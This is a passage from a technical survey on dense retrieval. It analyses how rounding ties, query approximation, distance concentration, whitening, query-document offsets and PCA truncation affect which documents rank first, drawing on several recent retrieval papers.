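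Yang, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval*, measured how much nDCG@10 depends on the order of tied documents. They scored each query twice, placing the relevant documents first within each tie and then last. The table gives the average difference between the two scores, in points out of 100. MIRACL is a set of Wikipedia searches with 100 candidates per query, and MTEB-R combines ten English datasets with 1,000 candidates per query.

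| Encoder | MIRACL, BF16 scores | MTEB-R, BF16 scores | Both, with 32-bit scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| multilingual-e5-large | 4.62 | 4.46 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 1.90 | 1.19 | 0.00 |

For the last column, Yang and colleagues left the encoder in BF16 and computed only the final dot products in 32-bit precision. This removed the uncertainty, so the ties came from rounding the scores, not from the encoder's lower precision.

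Low precision hardly changed the average quality of the results. With ties broken at random, E5 would score 64.81 on MIRACL, against 64.78 in full precision. The software instead kept tied documents in the order the dataset stored them, and E5 scored 65.70. Yang and colleagues suspect that relevant documents tend to come earlier in the dataset, which would make low precision look like an improvement.

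E5's results depend two to four times as much on ties as Qwen3's, as one would expect if E5's scores fall within a narrower range. But Yang and colleagues do not attribute the difference to anisotropy, and the two encoders differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show whether anisotropy is the cause.

### Approximated queries in LatentRAG

A system that only approximates a query's embedding also introduces an error. *LatentRAG* (Zheng and Worring, 2026) studies question-answering systems in which a language model searches several times, normally writing out a new query for each search. Because writing takes most of the time, Zheng and Worring trained the language model to pass its internal vectors straight to the retrieval model, which turns them into a query embedding. Training pushed the resulting document scores towards those the written query would give. Response times fell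 by about 90%.

They tested the method with five retrieval models on seven question sets, searching 21 million Wikipedia passages. They trained two versions, one on search records from an existing system called Search-R1 and one on records from another called AutoRefine, and compared each version with the system that supplied its records. The table gives the relative change in the share of exactly correct answers.

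| Retrieval model | Compared with Search-R1 | Compared with AutoRefine |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | +2.3% | +2.5% |
| jina-embeddings-v5-text-nano | +1.8% | +1.6% |
| F2LLM-v2-330M | +1.0% | −0.4% |
| harrier-oss-v1-270m | −1.1% | −2.7% |
| e5-base-v2 | −4.0% | −3.6% |

To find out why E5 lost the most, Zheng and Worring embedded the whole Wikipedia collection with each model and measured the cosine between every document and the mean direction. E5's documents were by far the most concentrated around that direction. Zheng and Worring suggest that small approximation errors in such a narrow cloud of embeddings may completely change the search results, and that adapting to the cloud may disturb the language model's own representations.

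Both explanations are conjectures. The flipping condition supports the first if the approximation error is about as large for E5 as for the other models, but Zheng and Worring do not report this comparison. They also did not centre E5's embeddings to see whether the loss would disappear.

The E5 version did better than Search-R1 on the test questions of Natural Questions and HotpotQA, the two datasets that supplied its training questions, but worse on the other five datasets. A narrow cloud should make errors harmful on every dataset, so it can explain this difference only if the errors are larger on unfamiliar kinds of question.

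Retrieving different documents also doesn't necessarily make answers worse. With Qwen3, the method retrieved only 59% of the documents that Search-R1 found, yet answered slightly more questions correctly. A variant trained to directly match the original query embeddings raised the overlap to 68% but gave fewer correct answers.

### Distance concentration

Score gaps also depend on the number of dimensions. The squared distance between two random points is a sum with one term per coordinate. If the $m$ terms are independent, the sum grows in proportion to $m$, but its standard deviation only in proportion to $\sqrt m$. Distances therefore vary less, relative to their average, as dimensions are added, an effect called distance concentration. Cosines between random vectors centred on the origin also vary less. They average zero, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt m$, which is 0.1 in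 100 dimensions and 0.01 in 10,000.

*Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality* (Lakshman, Munyampirwa and colleagues, 2025) traces the general result to Beyer and colleagues (1999). If the variance of the distances divided by the square of their mean tends to zero as the number of dimensions grows, the farthest point becomes hardly farther away than the nearest. Durrant and Kabán (2009) proved a converse, that if this ratio does not tend to zero, the contrast between near and far remains in a large enough collection.

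A larger collection narrows the gaps too, but slowly. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 500 is about 3 standard deviations above the average, the best of a million 4.9 and the best of ten million 5.3. The average gap between the top two scores is roughly one standard deviation divided by 3, 4.9 or 5.3 respectively. For a million random vectors with 1,024 dimensions, this gap is about 0.006, and having ten times as many documents reduces it by less than a tenth. The gap between ranks 10 and 11 is only about a tenth of the gap between the top two, so a small shift can change the last places in a result list much more easily than the first.

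Lopez Fune tested these effects on synthetic data. He generated sets of 500 points with 2 to 10,000 independent coordinates from seven probability distributions, and analysed each set before and after standardising every coordinate to mean 0 and variance 1. Before standardisation, distributions that produce only positive numbers had high mean cosines at every dimension. For Poisson-distributed coordinates with an average of 3, the theoretical mean cosine is 0.75. The above-zero average alone produces this large common component. After standardisation, all seven distributions behaved almost identically beyond about 100 dimensions. The spread of the cosines and the gaps between the top scores both shrank as $1/\sqrt m$.

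When Lopez Fune perturbed the vectors slightly, the lists of nearest neighbours overlapped less and the top result changed more often as the dimension rose. This result is hard to interpret because he does not state the size of the perturbation. The effect of a random shift on a score difference shrinks as $1/\sqrt m$, as do the gaps. For 500 random unit vectors, a typical random shift has to be about 0.24 long to change the top result in either 100 or 10,000 dimensions. A shift aimed at the runner-up needs a length of only 0.024 in 100 dimensions and 0.0024 in 10,000. By this estimate, concentration makes rankings more vulnerable to aimed shifts but not to random shifts of a fixed length.

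### Why text is different

Independent coordinates are a poor model of text. Documents about the same subject resemble each other in many coordinates at once, and a query usually has some relevant documents and many unrelated ones. As a result, some distances stay much shorter than others, however many coordinates the encoder produces. Lopez Fune acknowledges that semantic structure and anisotropy in real embeddings may strengthen or weaken the effects he measured.

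Lakshman and colleagues compared the two situations directly by generating a million vectors with independent Gaussian coordinates and another million grouped into five clusters. They searched both collections with two common approximate methods, which save time by examining only some of the vectors. On the independent data, the methods found fewer of the true ten nearest neighbours as the dimension rose, with accuracy already reduced at 32 dimensions, but they remained accurate on the clustered data.

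Real embeddings also keep their contrast, the ratio of the distance to the farthest vector to the distance to the nearest. Lakshman and colleagues measured this ratio for query vectors in ColBERT, a search model that stores one vector for every token. The lowest ratio in each collection of documents ranged from 1.9 to 2.6 across five collections.

These findings concern the contrast between the nearest and farthest vectors, but a search operator needs to know whether the top results will keep their order. Contrast keeps a question about tax law from retrieving recipes, but two passages about the same tax rule can still have almost equal scores and compete for the top places. Clusters can therefore keep the results on the right subject even when a small shift changes their order.

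### Random noise on word embeddings

Asghar and colleagues found a related pattern in real word vectors while studying a method for hiding sensitive text. The method adds random noise to each word's vector and replaces the word with the one nearest to the result. With moderate noise, it returned either the original word or a completely different one. It hardly ever returned one of the original's 100 nearest neighbours, although one would expect mostly synonyms and related words. In one example, "diagnosed with depression" became "diagnosed with evanston".

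The explanation is a version of the flipping condition in which the query starts exactly on a stored vector. The original word $w$ remains nearest as long as the noise, measured along the line from $w$ to each other word, covers less than half the distance between them. Reversing the order of two neighbours takes much less. Asghar and colleagues averaged these thresholds over 5,000 random words in each of several vocabularies:

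| Word vectors (300 dimensions) | To replace the original with its nearest neighbour | To put the 2nd neighbour ahead of the 1st | To put the 101st neighbour ahead of the 1st |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, trained on Wikipedia | 2.90 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| Word2Vec | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| fastText | 1.49 | 0.24 | 0.91 |

Each number is the distance the noise must move the vector along the line between the two words being compared. Noise strong enough to make another word nearer than the original is far stronger than needed to reorder the original's neighbours. GloVe's vocabulary has 400,000 words and only 100 of them count as close, so the new nearest word is usually a distant one.

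Asghar and colleagues argue that the problem arises because even a word's nearest neighbour is far away compared with the differences between one neighbour's distance and the next. They argue that ordinary distance concentration is not the cause, since these vectors do place similar words near each other. Extra dimensions did not make the problem much worse. Between the 25- and 200-dimensional versions of GloVe trained on Twitter, the threshold for replacing the original word rose by a factor of 2.5, while the noise along any one line grew by a factor of about 2.8.

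A search query rarely coincides with a stored document, so its top results are more like the first and second neighbours in the table than like the original word. Those two neighbours swap places with about a tenth of the noise needed to displace the original word.

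## When are low-variance directions the sensitive ones?

By the flipping condition, a query shift of length $\varepsilon$ along the principal direction $v_k$ changes the score gap between documents $x$ and $y$ by $\varepsilon(x_k-y_k)$, where $x_k$ and $y_k$ are their coordinates along $v_k$. These coordinates are almost equal when $v_k$ is a low-variance direction, so the shift should usually change the gap very little.

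### The case against

Suppose we draw documents $x$ and $y$ at random from the collection. Their coordinates along $v_k$ each have variance $\lambda_k$, so the difference between the coordinates has variance $2\lambda_k$. A query shift of length 1 along $v_k$ therefore typically changes the score gap by $\sqrt{2\lambda_k}$. If the documents' standard deviation along $v_k$ is 0.3, that change is 0.42. If the standard deviation is 0.02, the change is 0.028, and a shift has to be 15 times as long to have the same effect.

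Similarly, when a document moves, its score changes by $\varepsilon q_k$. If queries are spread in the same way as documents, $q_k$ is small wherever $\lambda_k$ is small.

This argument applies to one direction at a time, but small variances can add up. Nine hundred directions with a standard deviation of 0.01 have a combined variance of 0.09, the same as one direction with a standard deviation of 0.3. A shift chosen for a particular pair of documents can combine their differences along all nine hundred directions, which makes it as effective as a shift along the single high-variance direction. A random shift does not have this advantage, because its effects along the different directions mostly cancel.

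Even a single low-variance direction can be the sensitive one if the leading candidates have similar coordinates along the high-variance directions, if the system whitens its vectors, or if queries as a group have a large coordinate along a direction in which documents barely vary.

### When the leading candidates agree

The serious candidates for first place are not random documents. They are usually about the same subject and may differ mainly in details.

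This example uses only two of the many centred coordinates of a query and three documents, so the vectors are shorter than 1. Across the whole collection, the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.3 and the second 0.02.

- The query is $q=(0.40,\ 0.01)$.
- Document A, the best match, is $(0.40,\ 0.02)$.
- Document B, on the same subject, is $(0.39,\ -0.02)$.
- Document C, on a different subject, is $(-0.30,\ 0)$.

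The dot products with the query are 0.1602 for A, 0.1558 for B and −0.12 for C. The table gives the length of the query shift that brings each of the other documents level with A.

| Document | Shift along the low-variance direction | Shift along the high-variance direction |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| C | 14 | 0.40 |

For B, the low-variance direction is four times as sensitive as the high-variance one, because A and B differ by 0.04 along the first and 0.01 along the second. C is like a random document. It differs from A by 0.70 along the high-variance direction and 0.02 along the low-variance one. A low-variance shift would need a length of 14 to swap A and C in the ranking, which is impossible because two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart.

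Shifts along the two directions also cause different errors. A shift of 0.11 along the low-variance direction replaces A with another document on the same subject. A shift of 0.40 along the high-variance direction nearly cancels the query's first coordinate, and the unrelated document C takes first place before B can.

Even for A and B, which direction is more sensitive depends on how we measure a small shift. A shift of 0.11 along the low-variance direction is 5.5 times the documents' standard deviation in that direction, while a shift of 0.44 along the other is only about 1.5 times. If rewording moves queries in proportion to the spread of ordinary texts, a shift along the high-variance direction is still more likely to cause a swap. The low-variance direction is more sensitive if the disturbance is about the same size in every direction, as random noise may be, or if an attacker chooses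 the disturbance.

The example also assumes that A and B agree very closely along the first direction. They differ there by a fortieth of 0.42, the typical difference between two random documents. When there are many high-variance directions, high scores alone don't produce such agreement, because documents with different coordinates can reach the same score. If documents followed a multivariate normal distribution, selecting those with equal scores would remove the variance of one combination of coordinates and leave the rest. The top-scoring documents agree along many high-variance directions only if the collection forms clusters, for example by subject.

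*LiteEmbed* (2026) provides some evidence of this in CLIP, a model that places images and texts in the same space. It compares 75 classes from five categories: dogs, cats, vehicles, food and buildings. Along the first principal component, the average distance between classes from different categories was 5.02 times the distance between classes from the same category. This component separates dogs from food much better than it separates one breed from another.

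But a fivefold reduction may not be enough. With the standard deviations in the example, it would lower the typical difference along the first direction from 0.42 to about 0.08, still about three times the typical difference along the second. *LiteEmbed* also counts every component after the first as carrying fine distinctions, including the second, which has the second-highest variance. Its result shows that the top direction does little to separate close competitors, but not that the lowest-variance directions account for most of the separation.

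Evidence from text search supports the same conclusion. In *Geometric Structure Predicts Per-Example Neighborhood Loss Under PCA Truncation* (2026), nearest-neighbour lists lost 22% of their overlap with the originals when the embeddings kept 128 principal directions, and 51% when they kept 32. The discarded directions therefore help determine which documents are nearest, but many of them, such as the 33rd, have far more variance than the lowest-variance directions.

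*More Than Efficiency* (2026) argues that low-variance components often contain noise or leftovers from the encoder's original training domain. If so, the order of A and B may be partly arbitrary, and a swap may do little harm to an ordinary user, though it still matters if B contains an attacker's text.

For text search, the claim that the leading candidates differ mainly along low-variance directions is still an inference. Neither *LiteEmbed* nor the truncation study tested it directly, which would mean taking the top twenty documents for each query and measuring how much they differ along each principal direction of the whole collection.

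### When the system whitens its vectors

Whitening subtracts the mean and divides each coordinate along a principal direction by its standard deviation $\sqrt{\lambda_k}$. A query shift of length $\varepsilon$ along $v_k$ then becomes a shift of $\varepsilon/\sqrt{\lambda_k}$. Two random documents now typically differ by $\sqrt2$ along every direction, so the effect of the shift on their score gap is

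$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\lambda_k}}\cdot\sqrt2=\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{2}{\lambda_k}},\qquad\text{compared with}\qquad \varepsilon\sqrt{2\lambda_k}\quad\text{before whitening.}$$

Whitening reverses the ranking of directions by sensitivity. For directions with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.02, a shift of length 1 changes the gap by 0.42 and 0.028 respectively before whitening, and by 4.7 and 71 after. Whitening also stretches the gaps themselves, so we can use these numbers to compare directions, but not to compare the system before and after whitening.

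That comparison requires recomputing the gaps. In the example, the whitened vectors are $q=(1.33,\ 0.5)$, A $=(1.33,\ 1)$, B $=(1.3,\ -1)$ and C $=(-1,\ 0)$. The gap between A and B grows by a factor of about 240, from 0.0044 to 1.04. But the effect of a low-variance query shift grows by a factor of 2,500, because whitening divides both the shift and the difference between the documents by 0.02. The table gives the shifts, in the original units, that make each document tie with A.

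| Document and direction | Before whitening | After whitening |
|---|---|---|
| B, low-variance | 0.11 | 0.010 |
| B, high-variance | 0.44 | 9.4 |
| C, low-variance | 14 | 0.072 |
| C, high-variance | 0.40 | 0.46 |

Whitening reduces the shift needed to rank B first from 0.11 to about 0.01, roughly half a standard deviation. It also makes the low-variance direction more sensitive for an unrelated document, C, which agreement among the leading candidates does not do. Rescaling the whitened document vectors to length 1 before ranking, as a system using cosine similarity would, leaves the shift for B at 0.010.

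Many methods whiten only partly. *Spectral Tempering for Embedding Compression in Dense Passage Retrieval* describes a family that multiplies each coordinate, in queries and documents alike, by $\lambda_k^{-\gamma/2}$. An exponent $\gamma$ of 0 leaves the coordinates as they are, and 1 whitens them fully. The effect of a query shift on the gap between two random documents is then

$$\varepsilon\sqrt2\,\lambda_k^{1/2-\gamma}.$$

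At $\gamma=0.5$, a common compromise, all directions are equally sensitive, whatever their variance. Below 0.5, the high-variance directions are more sensitive. The low-variance directions become the more sensitive ones only when $\gamma$ exceeds 0.5, which is more than halfway to full whitening.

Whitening also has to keep the low-variance directions. *Spectral Tempering* sets its whitening exponent by comparing the variance of the last direction it keeps with a noise floor, the average of the smallest tenth of the eigenvalues. It whitens almost fully when it compresses the vectors to 64 coordinates, because the last one's variance is still well above the floor, and hardly at all when it keeps nearly all the coordinates. The rule is meant to improve retrieval, since full whitening amplifies noise in the tail of small eigenvalues, but it also avoids combining strong whitening with very flat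 directions.

*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) uses similar algebra to guarantee that a model's output stays the same under small shifts. The method adds random noise to an input and shapes the noise to match the covariance of the input's neighbours. The guarantee covers a ball of radius $R$ in whitened coordinates. In the original coordinates, it reaches $R\sqrt{\lambda_k}$ along the $k$-th principal direction, where $\lambda_k$ is the neighbours' variance, so it covers larger shifts in directions where the neighbours vary more.

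A guarantee that covers only small shifts does not prove that the output is fragile, because the output may withstand much larger ones. One way to limit the problem, which the method uses, is to set a minimum for the eigenvalues before dividing by their square roots. With a minimum standard deviation of 0.05, whitening would multiply a shift along the lowest-variance direction in the example by 20 instead of 50.

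The reversal holds for random document pairs in any encoder's output, and operators do whiten text embeddings. *Spectral Tempering* tested whitening on six text encoders, but it measured the quality of results for ordinary, undisturbed queries. The algebra doesn't show how much typos and rewording move queries along low-variance directions.

### When queries differ from documents as a group

The effect of moving a document along a direction depends on the query's coordinate in that direction, not on how much the documents vary along it. In the example, the query's low-variance coordinate is 0.01, so B would have to move 0.44 along that direction to tie with A, but only 0.011 along the high-variance direction. The ranking can therefore be most sensitive to query shifts along one direction and to document shifts along the other, even for the same query and the same two documents.

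Now suppose that every query has a coordinate of 0.30 along the low-variance direction, perhaps because queries are questions and documents are statements. This hardly affects ordinary rankings, because documents differ by only about 0.02 along that direction, which changes their scores by about 0.30 × 0.02 = 0.006. If all documents had the same coordinate, the offset would cancel, as the common component does. *Chaos in the Text* (2026) notes this cancellation for image searches with text queries.

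Anyone who can move a single document can make use of the offset. The table gives the scores for three queries on different subjects, and B's score after B moves by 0.1 along either direction.

| Query | A | C | B, original | B, moved along the low-variance direction | B, moved along the high-variance direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.40, 0.30) | 0.166 | −0.120 | 0.150 | 0.180 | 0.190 |
| (0.10, 0.30) | 0.046 | −0.030 | 0.033 | 0.063 | 0.043 |
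| (−0.20, 0.30) | −0.074 | 0.060 | −0.084 | −0.054 | −0.104 |

Moving B along the low-variance direction adds 0.03 to its score for every query, which puts it first for two of them. C stays first for the third query, where B would have to move 0.48 to overtake it. Moving B along the high-variance direction works better for the first query but fails for the second and lowers B's score for the third. In this example, an attacker who knows the query would choose the high-variance direction, while one who wants to appear in the results for many unknown queries would do better with the low-variance direction.

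Ordinary documents can't easily match this gain, because the moved document is four standard deviations from the average along a direction in which the others vary little. Rescaling it to length 1 only slightly reduces the gain. A document of length 1 that moves by 0.1 at right angles to itself becomes about 0.5% longer, so if its original score was 0.8, rescaling lowers the gain from 0.03 to about 0.026.

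Some items score highly for many queries even when no attacker has altered them. *Nearest Neighbor Normalization Improves Multimodal Retrieval* (2024) describes images that have high cosine similarity with a wide range of captions. The paper's method estimates each image's advantage by averaging its scores with the most similar captions in a reference set. A coordinate shared by the queries could produce this advantage, but so could other features of the embedding space.

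The best measurements of an offset between queries and stored items come from searches across media. They use the Mahalanobis distance, which divides a vector's deviation from the mean along each principal direction by the standard deviation there:

$$d_M(q)=\sqrt{\sum_k\frac{(q_k-\mu_k)^2}{\lambda_k}}.$$

Mahalanobis distance gives heavy weight to deviations along low-variance directions. *RoarGraph* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared text queries with collections of images and video. The text queries were 10 to 100 times farther from the collections in Mahalanobis distance than queries of the same kind as the stored items. By a measure based on ordinary distance, the text queries and the collections were only 1.7 to 2.9 times as far apart as two samples from the same collection.

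The difference between the two results suggests that the offset lies partly along low-variance directions. Two of the three collections have 512-dimensional vectors, whose average squared Mahalanobis distance from their own mean is 512. A query ten times as far away has a squared distance of about 51,200. If all vectors have length 1, no query can be more than 2 from the mean in ordinary distance. To reach 51,200, the query must then differ from the mean partly along directions with a variance below 0.0001, whereas the average variance could be as high as 0.002.

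*Adapting Graph Construction with Learned Matrices for Cross-Modal Vector Search* (2026) also uses Mahalanobis distances to show that queries from another medium follow a different distribution. But *Survey of Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search over the Vector-Scalar Hybrid Data* (2025) cautions that the measure separates the groups so well largely because text and image embeddings hardly overlap. Text queries and text documents may be much harder to tell apart.

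*Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search* (2025) offers evidence that queries and documents differ. It computes a separate mean vector for each, using about 10,000 texts per mean, because queries tend to be short and interrogative while documents are longer and descriptive. In the example, subtracting the mean query from every query would also remove the shared coordinate of 0.30, and with it the gain that B makes on every query.

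Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, found that queries from different text collections tend to gather in similar regions, away from the documents. They used public queries to place malicious vectors in other collections. The attack had little effect on four of 14 collections, and those four had high average cosines between queries and documents, from 0.59 to 0.95.

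These results show that queries and documents are offset from each other in text retrieval, but not in which direction. The average cosine between queries and documents equals the dot product of their mean vectors, so it can't show which principal directions separate the groups. An operator could find out by comparing the mean query's coordinate along each direction with the documents' standard deviation along it. Until someone reports that comparison for text, the claim that the offset lies along low-variance directions rests on the derivation and the results for images and video.

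### The idea's origin in image classification

The suspicion that low-variance directions are the sensitive ones comes from research on adversarial images, which are altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change a classifier's answer. *Implicit Generative Modeling of Random Noise during Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) reports that Hendrycks and Gimpel whitened images in 2017 and found that adversarial images varied more than clean ones along the later principal components, which are the low-variance directions.

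Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018), in *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, showed how such directions can make a classifier vulnerable. A simple classifier computes the dot product of an image $x$ with a weight vector $w$ and decides by its sign. Suppose that natural images have no component along some direction $u$, so $u\cdot x=0$. Replacing $w$ with $w+ku$ changes nothing for natural images:

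$$(w+ku)\cdot x=w\cdot x.$$

However, adding a change of length $\varepsilon$ along $u$ moves the result by $k\varepsilon$. If $k$ is large enough, even a change too small to notice can determine the result.

Tanay and colleagues tried this on handwritten 3s and 7s, using the principal component with the least variance as $u$. Five classifiers with values of $k$ from 0 to 100 all had an error rate of 2.0%, but as $k$ rose, smaller changes to an image could make them misclassify it. Modifying the first layer of a neural network for house numbers in the same way left its accuracy at 92.0%, but reduced the median image change needed to cause a misclassification from 1.5 to 0.067.

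They also showed that training can create the weakness. They took faint patterns from the directions that hold the last 0.5% of the variance, added them to some training images, and assigned those images to a target class. Altering 0.1% of the training images was enough to make a modern network respond strongly to such a pattern.

Tanay and colleagues conclude that low-variance components are sufficient for adversarial vulnerability. Their experiments show that someone can always build such a weakness into a classifier, but not that ordinary training does so. *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (2017) provides related evidence from "anti-whitening", which shrinks low-variance components further before classification so that an attacker has to make larger changes to exploit them. This increased the average distance from an image to the point where the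 classifier changes its answer.

Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, examined three untampered classifiers on each of four image tasks. For 10,000 images in each test, he searched for the smallest change that altered the classifier's answer and measured how much of that change lay along each principal component.

| Components | Share of the images' variance | Contribution to the change |
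|---|---|---|
| Highest-variance | 70% | About 1% or less in total |
| Middle | 29% | Largest per component |
| Lowest-variance | 1% | Little per component, but usually 40–80% in total |

The result partly supports the original suspicion, since the highest-variance components contribute almost nothing. But the most important individual components are in the middle of the variance range, and the lowest-variance ones matter because there are so many of them. Mouton's measure also gives more weight to large groups, because it sums absolute values instead of squares. If one component changes by 1 and a hundred others change by 0.1 each, the hundred make up 91% of the total by absolute values but only half of the squared length.

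Much of this does not carry over to ranking by dot product. When documents $x$ and $y$ are ranked for a query, the difference $x-y$ corresponds to the classifier's weight vector. Training can give a classifier a large weight along a direction in which images never vary, but two ordinary documents can't differ much along a direction in which documents barely vary.

The three conditions either replace that large weight or make it unnecessary. Whitening magnifies small differences. Agreement among the leading candidates makes their differences along high-variance directions small. An attacker can also create an unusual document $y+ku$, which scores the same as $y$ for queries with no component along $u$ but gains $k\varepsilon$ when a query moves by $\varepsilon$ in that direction. If every vector has length 1, however, $k$ can't be much larger than 1, far below the factor of 40 that Tanay and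 colleagues used in the house-number network.

The encoder is another obstacle, because an attacker who edits a text can't choose the embedding's coordinates. Tanay and colleagues found their method most effective in a network's early layers, because small changes to an image tend not to move the activations of later layers along their low-variance directions. Text embeddings come from the end of a network, so it may be similarly hard to move them along their low-variance directions by editing the text. An encoder may still have weaknesses that let a small edit move the embedding a long way, but they can't be found from the variance of the document embeddings.

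### Size and direction in a test of reworded queries

Woo, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, tested whether the size or the direction of a query's shift better explains lost results in searches for sound recordings. A language model rewrote each caption as a command, a question, an indirect request, a key phrase and a statement, all with the same meaning. They compared the correct recording's rank before and after each rewording. With 3,305 captions, five rewordings per caption and four retrieval models, this gave 66,100 comparisons.

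The table gives the correlation between three measurements and the number of places the correct recording lost.

| Measurement | Correlation with places lost |
|---|---|
| Distance the query moved (1 minus the cosine) | 0.084 |
| Fall in the correct recording's score | 0.508 |
| Fall in its lead over the highest-scoring wrong recording | 0.615 |

The two higher correlations arise partly because the scores also determine the ranks, so Woo and colleagues call the relationship diagnostic, not causal. The low correlation for distance is more informative, since a query could have lost more places just by moving farther. When they searched all four collections together, however, this correlation ranged from −0.016 for captions from one collection to 0.361 for captions from another.

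Woo and colleagues also examined the direction of the shift separately from its length. They first used the collection, the retrieval model and the form of the query to predict the number of places lost, and the correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.174. Adding the length of the shift raised the correlation only to 0.206, while adding how far the query moved towards or away from the correct recording raised it to 0.500.

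They also tried the component of the shift along the line between the correct recording and its strongest rival, which is close to the quantity in the flipping condition. That gave 0.422. It may have predicted less well because it covers only one rival, while a recording that falls dozens of places passes many.

The effect of a rewording depended on the collection. Key phrases lowered the correct recording by an average of 115 places in the ranking for the Clotho collection but raised it by 40 for MECAT. Choosing the rewording that moved the query least reduced the average loss from 3.9 places to 1.9. Choosing the one that best preserved the correct recording's lead produced an average gain of 19.5 places, but that choice requires already knowing the correct answer.

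The pattern also held for three retrieval models that their developers had designed or tested for varied wording. Their correlations with distance ranged from 0.05 to 0.17, and their correlations with the lost lead ranged from 0.47 to 0.51.

Distance may explain so little because turning a caption into a request moves the query along directions in which recordings barely differ. Low-variance directions would then be the insensitive ones here, since even long shifts along them would leave the ranking almost unchanged. But the shifts may instead follow high-variance directions that are at right angles to the differences between closely ranked recordings. Woo and colleagues did not measure how much the recordings vary along the shifts, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

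## What happens when some directions are removed, rescaled or disturbed?

Deleting a direction shows how much of the ranking depends on it. If a system deletes the principal direction $v_k$ from queries and documents alike, the score gap between documents $x$ and $y$ changes by $q_k(x_k-y_k)$. If queries are spread in the same way as documents, the typical size of this change is

$$\sqrt{\lambda_k}\cdot\sqrt{2\lambda_k}=\sqrt2\,\lambda_k.$$

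Deleting a direction has an effect proportional to its variance, whereas shifting the query by a fixed distance has an effect proportional to the standard deviation. Deletion typically changes a gap by 0.13 for a direction with a standard deviation of 0.3, and by 0.0006 for one with a standard deviation of 0.02.

Suppose a cloud of embeddings has one direction with a standard deviation of 0.3 and nine hundred with 0.01, so that each part holds half the variance. Deleting all nine hundred typically changes the gap between two documents' scores by 0.004, a thirtieth of the effect of deleting the single large direction. In a collection of a million documents whose scores follow a bell curve, the gap between ranks 10 and 11 would be about 0.002, which is smaller than that change. Deleting low-variance directions should therefore reorder documents with nearly equal scores but leave the broad order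 unchanged.

### Keeping only the leading directions

*Geometric Structure Predicts Per-Example Neighborhood Loss Under PCA Truncation* measured both effects on SciFact, a collection of 5,183 scientific abstracts with 300 test queries. The encoder was all-MiniLM-L6, which has 384 directions. Quality is in points out of 100.

| Directions kept | Nearest neighbours lost | Fall in nDCG@10 | Fall in recall@10 |
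|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 22% | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| 64 | – | 10.5 | 9.2 |
| 32 | 51% | 19.2 | 18.6 |

With 128 directions, more than a fifth of the top ten changed, but recall fell by only 2.6 points. Most of the documents that dropped out were therefore not relevant.

Removing fewer directions comes closer to isolating the effect of the low-variance ones. When MiniLM lost only the third of its directions with the lowest variance (128 directions), 872 sentences from film reviews kept an average of 72% of their ten nearest neighbours. However, MiniLM spreads its variance more evenly than most encoders, so the variance in those 128 directions is not especially low.

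Large encoders can lose far more directions without harm. *Spectral Tempering* cut the embeddings of gte-Qwen2-7B from 3,584 directions to the 768 with the most variance. The quality score changed from 66.8 to 67.1 on Natural Questions, from 39.1 to 38.8 on the web-search collection MS MARCO and from 61.8 to 62.3 on financial questions. It stayed at 95.2 on a fact-checking collection. The 2,816 removed directions, almost four fifths of the total, contributed practically nothing to the quality of these results. Removing them may still have changed which irrelevant documents appeared, but the experiment did not compare the lists of retrieved documents.

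Removing low-variance directions hurts retrieval in some collections. *More Than Efficiency* deleted the lowest-variance tenth of directions from nine encoders on 14 datasets. When the principal directions were computed from queries and documents together, nDCG@10 rose in 71 of the 126 encoder-dataset combinations. But on Apps, which matches programming problems with code, it fell for eight of nine encoders, and one lost 53% of its score. When the directions were computed from queries alone, nDCG@10 rose in 95 combinations, and the largest loss on Apps was 16%.

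A possible reason follows from the formula for a deletion. If queries vary more than documents along a direction, $q_k$ and the direction's influence on the ranking are both larger than the documents' variance would suggest. Principal directions computed from the queries keep such a direction, while those computed mostly from documents may discard it. The two versions also subtract different mean vectors, so comparing them doesn't isolate this cause.

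### Which texts lose their neighbours

Texts differ widely in how many neighbours they lose, which the average losses don't show. In the truncation study, two properties of the full embeddings helped predict how many neighbours a text keeps in every encoder. One is the share of the text's own centred vector that lies in the retained directions. The other is contrast, the average similarity of the ten nearest neighbours minus that of the next twenty. For four modern sentence encoders, the correlation with neighbours kept was 0.11 to 0.25 for the retained share and 0.24 to 0.38 for contrast, after allowing for the other predictors.

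The score gap between ranks 10 and 11 barely predicted how much the top-ten list changed, with correlations of 0.00 to 0.08. That gap determines whether a very small disturbance can change the list at all. A cut that replaces several of the ten documents is a much larger disturbance, and its effect depends on how many other documents have scores just below the top ten.

Texts with very similar neighbours kept more of them. A text in a tight group often has a clear drop in similarity between the group and other texts, which makes its neighbours harder to replace. Once the analysis controlled for contrast and the retained share, the closeness of the neighbours added almost no information.

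On SciFact, queries with closer neighbours also lost less retrieval quality at 32 directions, with a correlation of 0.25. On the medical collection NFCorpus, the correlation was about zero. That test used a different encoder, and the closeness of neighbours varied only a third as much there, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

Some texts are easier to disturb than others, whatever the disturbance, so part of this fragility is unrelated to low-variance directions. For MiniLM, the closeness of a sentence's neighbours correlated at 0.42 with the number of neighbours kept after truncation, and at 0.28 with the number kept after random noise of comparable severity.

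### Why deleting random coordinates is different

A principal direction usually mixes many coordinates. In the tilted ellipse from the beginning, the variance was 1.8 along the cloud and 0.2 across it. Deleting the low-variance direction keeps 90% of the variance, while deleting either coordinate keeps 50%, and the remaining coordinate is a blend of the two directions.

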